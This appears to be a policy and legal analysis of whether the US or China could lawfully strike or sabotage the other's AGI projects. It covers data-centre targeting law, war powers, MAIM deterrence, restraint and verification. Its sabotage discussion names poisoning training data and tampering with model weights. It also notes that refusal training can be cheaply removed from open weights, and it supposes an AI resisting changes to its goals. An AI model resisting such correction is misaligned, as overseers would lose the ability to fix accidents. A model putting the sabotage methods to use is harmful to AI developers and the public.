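If states had a legal right to attack a project that was about to produce AGI, China would have it as well as the United States. The right would probably help China more at present, because American companies are ahead and so are more likely to reach that point. China could cite American officials who want to reach AGI first, much as the United States cited Iranian leaders' threats. Russia could claim the right too. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or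 stealing their rivals' models.

If building AGI justified an American strike on a Chinese training run, China would also have no right to defend itself, because a state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. In practice, China would still shoot at the bombers. The rule is tolerable when a state is about to attack someone, because it can call off its own attack. It is much less tolerable when both states are building the same technology and either could accuse the other of posing a threat.

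The United States would have particular reason to regret the change, because China's official view of when force is lawful is stricter than the American one. *The Cambridge Handbook of China and International Law* says that cyberattacks could lead China to adopt a more flexible approach. If the United States claimed that AGI justified force, China would have another reason to do so and a precedent to cite.

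Those who want the law to change reply that some threats never become imminent in the traditional sense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms follow strategic realities, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect states to find it easier to justify sabotaging one another's projects as governments come to understand superintelligence. They are right that the law can change. Governments have already loosened the imminence requirement for threats from terrorists, and a strict rule that left states defenceless would not last.

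Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law of force covers starting and fighting wars but neglects peacetime preparation, when engineers make design choices about AI and cyberweapons that shape later conflicts. This is a good reason to want rules on how states develop military AI, but it does not follow that each state should use force to impose its own version of them.

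Legal scholars have written little on whether a rival's AGI could itself justify self-defence. Most of their work on AI and the decision to use force concerns AI that helps governments make that decision. Erskine and Miller, introducing a journal's special issue on the subject, limit it to existing technologies. Grimal and Pollard (2022) go furthest towards relaxing the imminence requirement, arguing in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that AI systems should be able to authorise force lawfully against grave threats that are not imminent. But the AI in their argument assesses the threat rather than posing it. However good its judgement, it could not detect a decision to attack that the rival's leaders had not yet made.

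States can keep the present rule and still take exceptional cases into account. In *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, Vidmar prefers a strong general rule, with excuses that others consider case by case, to a rule with wide exceptions. He compares it to a speed limit, which more drivers will ignore if the law specifies when they may exceed it. A president who was certain that a Chinese project would destroy the United States might attack even if it were illegal. Other governments could then weigh the evidence and decide how harshly to respond, without having given every nuclear power advance permission to bomb its rivals' data centres.

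## Data centres as targets and the power to order an attack

A state that starts a war illegally must still choose its targets lawfully. The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, applies from the first attack. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, explains that it binds aggressor and victim equally. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in breach of the UN Charter, its choice of target could also violate the law of armed conflict. China might then have a right to defend itself, but deliberately bombing a purely civilian data centre in Virginia would still be a war crime.

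### What makes a data centre a lawful target

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows forces to target an object only if it is a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, even partly, must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that does not meet both conditions is civilian.

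China joined the Protocol in 1983. The United States signed but never ratified it, so only customary law binds it, though it accepts the Protocol's definition as customary. A party has duties under the Protocol only toward other parties and states that agree to apply it, so customary law would probably govern both countries in a war between them.

Attackers have to apply the tests to each object separately. Schmitt writes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a state may not treat a whole sector or network as one military objective. American planners therefore could not lawfully declare China's AI industry a target and bomb any data centre in it.

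The hardest case is a commercial data centre that is training a frontier model. If the company sells the model only to businesses and consumers, the data centre does not currently contribute to military action. It could still qualify as a military objective by its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Schmitt thinks this requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use the data centre militarily, and that the ability to convert it to military use is not enough.

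The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy, takes a broader view. It argues that a data centre may qualify as a military objective before any military use. It says a contract for military use can be enough evidence of the enemy's intentions, and so, in some circumstances, can exceptional processing power.

A contract is reasonable evidence that armed forces will use a model, but processing power is not, because every frontier data centre has a great deal of it. If processing power alone were enough, each country could lawfully bomb the other's largest data centres as soon as a war began. Even the stricter test requires less than the law of self-defence does. To call the data centre a military objective, the United States would need evidence only that China's armed forces were going to use the model, whereas to claim self-defence before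 being attacked, it would need evidence that China had decided to attack.

Past military use alone does not make a data centre a lawful target. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that the Indiana site could be a lawful target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects. If that work had finished and no more was planned, the site would be civilian again.

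The second test, military advantage, is hard for a preventive attacker to meet. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the advantage need not be immediate, but it must be concrete and perceptible. Preventing a rival from gaining an economic or political lead does not count, and an advantage in a war that may never happen is close to speculation.

Lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the legality of an attack. The Lieber Institute article suggests that destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the enemy has copies or alternatives. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that attackers must assess the advantage without regard to backups. Just Security takes a middle position, under which the target remains lawful but the advantage is small, so less civilian harm is acceptable. This view fits AI best, because losing one of ten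 training sites would still slow a project, though only slightly.

### The American view on war-sustaining targets

The United States also treats objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as lawful targets. The usual example is oil for export, which provides the enemy's army with money rather than fuel. On this view, an American lawyer could argue that a Chinese AI company was a lawful target because its earnings helped pay for the war.

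Most governments and commentators reject the American view. Schmitt, who agrees with them, points out that almost every productive business sustains a war in this sense. China could also turn the argument against American AI companies, which are bigger and contribute more to their country's economy, so the United States would expose its own data centres by relying on this view.

### Data centres with military and civilian users

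A data centre that serves only hospitals and banks is civilian, however important it is to the enemy's economy. One that runs military systems is usually a lawful target. Microsoft, for instance, reserves two groups of American data centres for the Defense Department. Kalpouzos thinks a centre that supports the Pentagon's main cloud programme can lawfully be targeted.

Suppose a Chinese data centre has ten halls in one building. One processes military intelligence, and the other nine serve hospitals and banks. Under the prevailing view, the entire building is a military objective. Schmitt would treat the nine civilian halls as protected if the attacker could identify the military hall and hit it alone.

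The attacker must then consider proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no fixed ratio. If no attack could hit the military hall without damaging the nine civilian halls, the United States and Israel would not count that damage, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would.

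Any attacker would have to count patients who could foreseeably die because their hospital lost its records. It would not have to count bank customers who only lost sight of their accounts, unless the outage led to something like severe hunger. But an attacker often cannot tell which hospitals a data centre serves, and the law requires it to consider only harm it could foresee.

The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If 400 people work in the building by day and 40 at night, it should attack at night unless there is a good military reason not to. An hour's warning would let the staff leave without giving the owner time to move tens of thousands of chips. But a warning would also alert the air defences, and the law does not require one when surprise is essential. If hackers could shut down the military hall without harming the other halls, the attacker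 should use a cyberattack instead of a bomb.

Defenders also have a duty to keep military computing away from civilian computing where they can, or at least away from health and banking data. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt 2026) warns that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Commercial data centres are cheaper and give armed forces better chips, so governments have strong reasons to neglect this duty.

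### Engineers and data

The engineers in a data centre are civilians even if the building is a lawful target. An attacker may not aim at them and must count their expected deaths when judging proportionality. They lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who steers a model through a cyberattack on enemy air defences probably takes a direct part, but one who trains a general-purpose model does not.

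Most of the experts consulted for the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities thought that weapons scientists keep their protection from attack. Some wondered whether this could hold in extreme cases, for people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. A government convinced that AGI was decisive might apply the same reasoning to a rival's best researchers. Such an exception would be dangerous because it would make a forecast about a technology a reason to kill civilians.

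Whether data is an object matters more for sabotage. In the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is an act of violence, and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought data was too intangible to be an object. On their view, hackers who erased a company's model weights without disabling any machines might not have attacked a civilian object. Others reply that the law would then protect paper hospital files but not digital ones. UNIDIR (2026) reports that, after more than ten years of talks at the United Nations, states still differ on the meaning of "attack" and the status of data.

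The critics have the better argument about hospital records, since people can die without them. It is less clear that the law should protect a model checkpoint that the company can restore from a copy in another city.

### What lawyers said about the Amazon attacks

Iranian state television said Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. But an attacker must establish a target's role before it attacks. Under the prevailing view, it must treat the target as civilian if that role is in doubt.

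Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the strikes likely war crimes, because no public information showed that armed forces used the data centres. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepted that there would be a serious case for attacking a centre that supported AI-enabled targeting, but found no public evidence that these ones did. Klonowska and Schmitt thought nobody could reach a definite verdict without knowing what the centres were doing and what Iran knew. They noted that the Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, though another country's forces might have used the sites.

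Any military use of the servers would probably be secret, so the lack of public evidence proves little about how they were used. But an attacker needs evidence of military use, and Iran has published none, so its strikes were probably unlawful. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, and say there was too little information to judge those strikes.

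Ukraine's attacks on Yandex in October raised the same question. According to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*, Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said the attacks probably broke the law. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák said there might be a case for such an attack if a centre was known to store military intelligence or run military AI. A government that bombed a training run would face similar demands for evidence, and might have to reveal its best intelligence to meet them.

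### Who could order an attack in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. In 1787 its drafters changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" war, partly so that the president could repel sudden attacks. A preventive strike does not repel an attack, so on the traditional reading the president would need Congress's approval to order one.

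Presidents claim much more under Article II, the part of the Constitution that sets out their powers. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, asks two questions about an operation that Congress has not approved:

1. Does it serve a sufficiently important national interest?
2. Would the expected hostilities be limited enough in nature, scope and duration that they would not amount to "war" in the constitutional sense?

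The Office applied this test to the bombing of Libya in 2011 and to missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018, and approved both. In 2011 it said that "war" would usually mean prolonged and substantial fighting that exposed American forces to significant risk. In 2018 it relied on the absence of ground troops, the limited mission and the efforts to avoid escalation.

A strike on Chinese data centres would easily pass the first part of the test, since the Office has accepted much weaker interests than preventing a rival from dominating the world. The second part is much harder to pass because the Office considers the hostilities that the government expects, which should include China's response. This would matter even if the president's lawyers described the attack as one night of missile strikes with no troops on the ground. Unlike Libya and Syria, which could do little to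 the United States, China could destroy American cities. Even a short nuclear war would not be limited in nature or scope.

A bombing raid on mainland China should therefore fail the test. If the agencies' plans weighed the risk of a general war, as Stokes wants, the Justice Department would find it hard to write that it expected only limited hostilities.

But the Office works for the president and might accept a prediction that China would back down. Courts have usually refused to hear lawsuits over presidents' decisions to use force, and none could rule before an attack took place. Before the large wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, the presidents obtained Congress's approval, though both said they did not need it. That took months of public debate, which a president planning a surprise attack would want to avoid.

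The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, would do little to stop a single strike on a data centre, because the strike would be over before the president's report to Congress was due. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours. If Congress has not approved the operation after 60 days, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely.

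Congress could try to forbid an attack in advance, but it would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. On 27 June 2025, five days after American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required Congress's approval for further hostilities.

### Covert action and military hacking

A president could order sabotage with much less scrutiny. The covert action law applies to operations meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight members, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.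 They cannot veto the operation, and secrecy makes it hard for them to organise opposition. A finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute.

Military hackers may not need a presidential finding, because since 2018 American law has treated secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which the covert action law does not cover. The Defense Department must notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours. A classified order that President Trump signed in 2018 let the defence secretary approve some operations without going through the White House each time.

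The same 2018 act authorises the military to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of Chinese cyberattacks against the United States. That authority would cover an operation against servers from which Chinese hackers were attacking American power companies. It would probably not cover an attack on a laboratory that was only training a model, so the president would have to rely on Article II.

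American law therefore places the fewest restrictions on the kind of attack that is easiest to start. Most members of Congress might first hear of the confrontation when China retaliated.

### Who decides in China

Formally, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, decides questions of war and peace. Its standing committee can declare a state of war if China suffers an armed attack while the full congress is not in session. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and leads the Communist Party.

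In practice, a few party leaders would decide, and Xi's view would almost certainly prevail. Deng Xiaoping and a small group around him decided on the 1979 invasion of Vietnam. Fewer senior officers are now in a position to advise against an attack. The military commission had seven members in 2022, but after Beijing announced investigations of two more generals in January 2026, only Xi and one general remained.

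China's National Defence Law, revised in 2020, lets the state mobilise when its sovereignty, security or "development interests" are under threat. Chinese leaders could treat the loss of their AI industry as a threat to development interests. The law does not specify who would approve a strike on a foreign data centre or what evidence they would need.

Even less is public about hacking. China's armed forces have had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024, while the Ministry of State Security runs its own operations, often through private contractors. Outsiders do not know which operations need Xi's approval. If an American training run failed and investigators traced the damage to a Chinese contractor, the US president might have to respond without knowing whether Xi had ordered the attack.

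## Threats of sabotage, promises of restraint and agreements

A US or Chinese leader who had decided to attack the other country's AI project could probably find a way around the law. Most proposals for preventing an attack therefore try to change what each government expects to gain from one. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways of influencing a rival into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial makes the rival's plan unlikely to work, and punishment makes the rival suffer for trying it. Inducement makes not attacking more attractive, for example through trade or a believable promise of safety.

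MAIM and the main alternative from RAND both rely mainly on denial, but they would deny different things. MAIM's proponents want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so that no state can use one to dominate the others. Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger want the American AI industry to be hard to disable, so that nobody gains much by attacking it.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

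Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM in March 2025, think rivals would have a strong motive to stop a superintelligence project whether or not its owner could control the resulting AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the rivals also have the means. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be housed easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If the leading state understands this, it should prefer a slower, more open competition to a war.

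The attacks form an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage to learn what to target. It then moves to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to tamper with training data, weights or chip production so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, it can openly hack cooling systems or nearby power plants. Kinetic strikes on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

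In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists more extreme steps that China might take against the United States. They include frequent assassinations of AI researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks these steps are much less likely than cyberattacks.

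Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that a victim can tell a warning from the start of a war. They propose building data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and having rivals inspect each other's sites with the help of AI. They also ask states not to protect their projects so heavily that sabotage stops working.

That last condition is the hardest to accept. Delaney points out that a government that favoured MAIM would not adopt the strongest cybersecurity, partly so that rivals could use hackers instead of missiles. But criminals and terrorists also steal data, and they have no data centres that could be sabotaged in return. Laboratories would therefore need security that could stop a terrorist group but not China's intelligence services.

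### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. But under MAD states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to strike a rival's AI project first. Hendrycks and Khoja call such a strike preemption and compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, though both kinds of attack are preventive.

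| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| What the response does | Destroys much of the attacker's country | Disables the project |
| What the responding state needs | Weapons that survive the first strike | The ability to spy on the project and reach it |
| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, the saboteur can stay hidden |

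Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would survive it and would very probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage doesn't meet four of these conditions and might not meet the other three.

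Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on tracing an attack. Their reply answers some of the seven points but makes others more serious, since a state that acts before any attack, based on a judgement about its rival's research, needs good intelligence and a clear threshold even more.

### The objections to MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a clear threshold exists, because the United States could advance towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the same problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on MAIM.

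Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold and propose the intelligence recursion instead. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation of AIs with no people involved. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

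The power grid is a weak comparison, because everyone knows that blacking out a country is a hostile act, whereas companies automate research for profit. If AI did 30 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after, rivals could easily disagree about when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to settle this by talking. If talking fails, they say, early sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed a line.

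This conflicts with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. Engineers who think their own mistake ruined a training run will not learn that China objects to it. Anonymous sabotage might still deter large projects by making them riskier. But a saboteur that wants to send a message has to let the victim know who did it, and would then lose much of the protection that makes sabotage safer than bombing.

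David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it proved faster, they would set the limit earlier and use inspections to enforce it.

The RAND critics also think an attacker would have too many targets. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the number directly, but say that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in very large data centres, and that protecting it would slow a project. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to respond to the threat by spreading out their training or moving it underground. MAIM may therefore work best at the start and weaken as states adapt. Its proponents partly accept this, since they hope it will hold for some years until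 states can move to a system they can verify.

Rehman and colleagues further argue that a state gains little by giving in to the threat. If it stops its project, it loses the project, and if it carries on and its rivals sabotage it, it also loses the project. Let V be what the state would gain by finishing, q the chance that its rivals stop it, and L any further loss that the sabotage would cause. Carrying on is better than stopping if

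(1 − q)V > qL.

If the further loss, L, is zero, the state should carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is 10 and the chance that sabotage succeeds, q, is 80 per cent, L has to exceed 2.5 to deter the state. If q is 50 per cent, L has to exceed 10.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but a government that expected to dominate the world would accept these costs. The threat is more likely to restrain a state that wants AI mainly for its economy, because V is smaller and losing commercial data centres makes L larger.

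Another RAND objection is that MAIM would create a hair-trigger balance, in which poor intelligence leads governments to attack early. Jason Ross Arnold similarly questioned in AI Frontiers how well rivals can observe each other. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate.

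The nuclear record does not support that last claim, since the United States let both the Soviet Union and China build the bomb. MAIM could also create new dangers, because each government would probably plant malicious code in the other's data centres to be ready to sabotage them. A defender who found the code could not tell whether it was a precaution or preparation for an imminent attack.

Wildeford and Delaney think threats of sabotage may not be believable. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also fail to see how dangerous a rival's AI was, or hesitate to attack something as normal as AI training.

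Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare such attacks, and that norms will change. They are probably right about mild forms of sabotage. But the most credible threats are of attacks that would cause the shortest delays. To stop a well-protected project for years, China would have to threaten attacks that it has good reason not to carry out.

### How likely MAIM is

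Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China then delays American AI by at least six months through its attacks (60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives

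0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Lowering each number by 10 percentage points would give a result of 15 per cent, and raising each by 10 points would give 39 per cent. The second of the original numbers seems too high, because no great power has ever attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime to stop it. Lowering that number to 20 per cent reduces the result to about 8 per cent.

Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM would be good. The answer to that question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without more time, and how someone values a future shared with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might welcome MAIM even at a considerable risk of war.

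### Promises of restraint

MAIM would make it harder for the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals even if it might gain one. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, whatever AI makes possible, and think it would serve America's own interest by making a preventive war less likely. This has some precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

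Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a promise that would be costly to break, for instance because it would ruin the country's reputation.
- A sunk cost is one that the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- An instalment cost is one that it will pay later, whatever it does.
- A reducible cost is one that it pays now but can recover by keeping its promise.

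Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint, because an aggressive United States would incur them too. Tying hands, which relies on punishment for breaking a promise, is somewhat better. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to.

Reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips suit this purpose because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still benefit from them. The host would have to return a deposit of money at some point, and an aggressive government could wait until then to attack.

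Even so, the deposit might be too small. Suppose the United States deposits assets worth 5 per cent of its annual output, and AI then makes its economy grow by 30 per cent a year. After ten years the economy is almost 14 times as large, and the deposit is worth less than 0.4 per cent of annual output. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also take its property back by force.

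Patell and Guest's other approach, which they call foreclosure guarantees, is to remove the option of domination. American developers could build models that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to do so. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

These guarantees have serious technical problems. Users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can, for little money, undo the training that makes a model refuse. China would have to confirm that every known American model was harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless model might help with ordinary research that led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. For a guarantee to last through many generations of models, the AI might have to resist changes to its goals, which could make accidents harder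 to correct.

A large shift in power therefore weakens both approaches. It makes almost any penalty small compared with the gains from domination and gives the dominant state new ways around restrictions it accepted when it was weaker.

More modest steps are possible now. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Congress could require earlier and wider notice of covert action, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, defined a significant conflict partly as combat lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be shorter. Such reforms could also backfire if China took them as a sign that the United States was close to a new weapon.

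Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it after it gained a decisive advantage. But he suggests it might hold back anyway, because even if it won a conflict with China, it would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and perhaps risk some of its cities.

Restraint is worth attempting because several measures together might lower China's fear enough to prevent an attack, even though no single measure would fully reassure it.

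### Resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country whose power grid and nuclear command system could withstand AI-run cyberattacks would have less to fear from a rival that reached AGI first, and would depend less on that rival's promises.

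Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy for the AI industry draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. Once the United States had missile submarines that would survive a Soviet first strike, a president had less reason to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to discourage attacks and keep progressing.

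Spare capacity, for instance, could reduce the incentive to attack, because an attacker would be risking a war for only a short delay. In the earlier example of a six-month training run that lost half its compute, replacing the chips within three months cut the delay from six months to six weeks.

Resilience would also help against accidents and criminals. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries are competing over the long run to gain the most from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, protecting the industry is worthwhile even if nobody attacks it.

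MAIM's proponents reasonably object that if China's leaders believe American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, a project they cannot sabotage will frighten them more than one they can. China might attack before the protection was finished, or prepare a much larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

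The choice between resilience and vulnerability depends largely on whether AGI would be decisive. Since that is unlikely, at least in the first years, resilience is the better general policy. The United States could still reduce the danger by first protecting systems whose safety threatens nobody, such as hospitals, the power grid and the data centres that serve ordinary customers. It should also welcome secure Chinese nuclear forces, because China has less reason to fear American AI if it is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

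Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that combines denial with heavy punishment, in which the United States would protect its AI projects, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. This would preserve the possibility of American dominance, and they think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. But it would give China no incentive to wait, because a frightened Chinese government would see a secret, well-protected project in a country that had refused to rule out dominating China.

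### A limit enforced by attack

Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes in 2023 to enforce a wider ban, with a worldwide ceiling on the compute used to train any model and a record of every specialised chip sold. He thought states would have to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce these limits. MIRI developed the idea into a 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement.

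Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that states would cheat if nobody could detect or punish it. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats of sabotage could eventually support enforceable agreements, so they and MIRI agree that limits on AI would have to be backed by force. They differ mainly over what to allow. Under MAIM, the leading states could keep developing AI under each other's watch, whereas MIRI's agreement would halt dangerous progress everywhere, including in the states that enforced it.

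A country enforcing a limit on others would make its motives easier to believe by accepting the same limit itself. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre while building a larger one, China would conclude that the United States wanted superintelligence for itself. Similarly, Delaney expects that Chinese sabotage would probably provoke the United States if China kept racing, but that a Chinese offer to stop racing too could lead to a settlement.

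The agreement would need very thorough verification. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of what the hypothetical frontier model described earlier would need. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about two years to reach that limit, but 1,000 would take less than 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find hidden groups of chips far smaller than a frontier data centre. States would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

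Few factories make advanced chips, so new chips would be fairly easy to count, but those already sold would be harder to find. Inspectors would also have to check what declared chips were being used for, perhaps with devices that confirm a chip's location or AI that examines a data centre without revealing its secrets. These methods are at an early stage. MIRI's draft would also ban some AI research, which would be much harder to detect than a thousand chips because it might involve only a dozen people working on a new idea.

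The threat to bomb a nuclear power that broke the agreement is hard to believe, especially if the enforcer thinks superintelligence is unlikely to cause extinction. Suppose a government believes that a secret project has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that bombing it would halve that chance but add a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Bombing could make sense, because it would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. If the government instead puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, bombing would reduce it by only half a point, and would be worthwhile only if extinction were more than ten times as bad as nuclear war.

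China would therefore have to believe that the American president was very afraid of superintelligence. President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he is not. The threat would be most credible between governments that were both convinced of the danger, but those governments would also have the least reason to cheat. The threat would be more useful against a third country without nuclear weapons.

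The United States and China would do better to rely on measures they might actually carry out against each other. If one state caught the other cheating, it could stop the other's chip supplies or resume its own programme. If both had placed many of their chips in other countries, as Patell and Guest suggest for the United States, those countries could switch them off. None of this would reliably stop a secret project with its own chips, so inspectors would still have to catch cheating early.

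### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments are discussing much more limited measures. A meeting between their leaders in Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for a channel for AI talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

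US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two countries can discuss these dangers fairly easily because neither has to accuse the other of wrongdoing.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several specialists on the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to be used if, for example, an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council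 official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, partly because China still believes it can catch up.

In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the dialogue had been set up and would help prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November has taken place.

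Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures.

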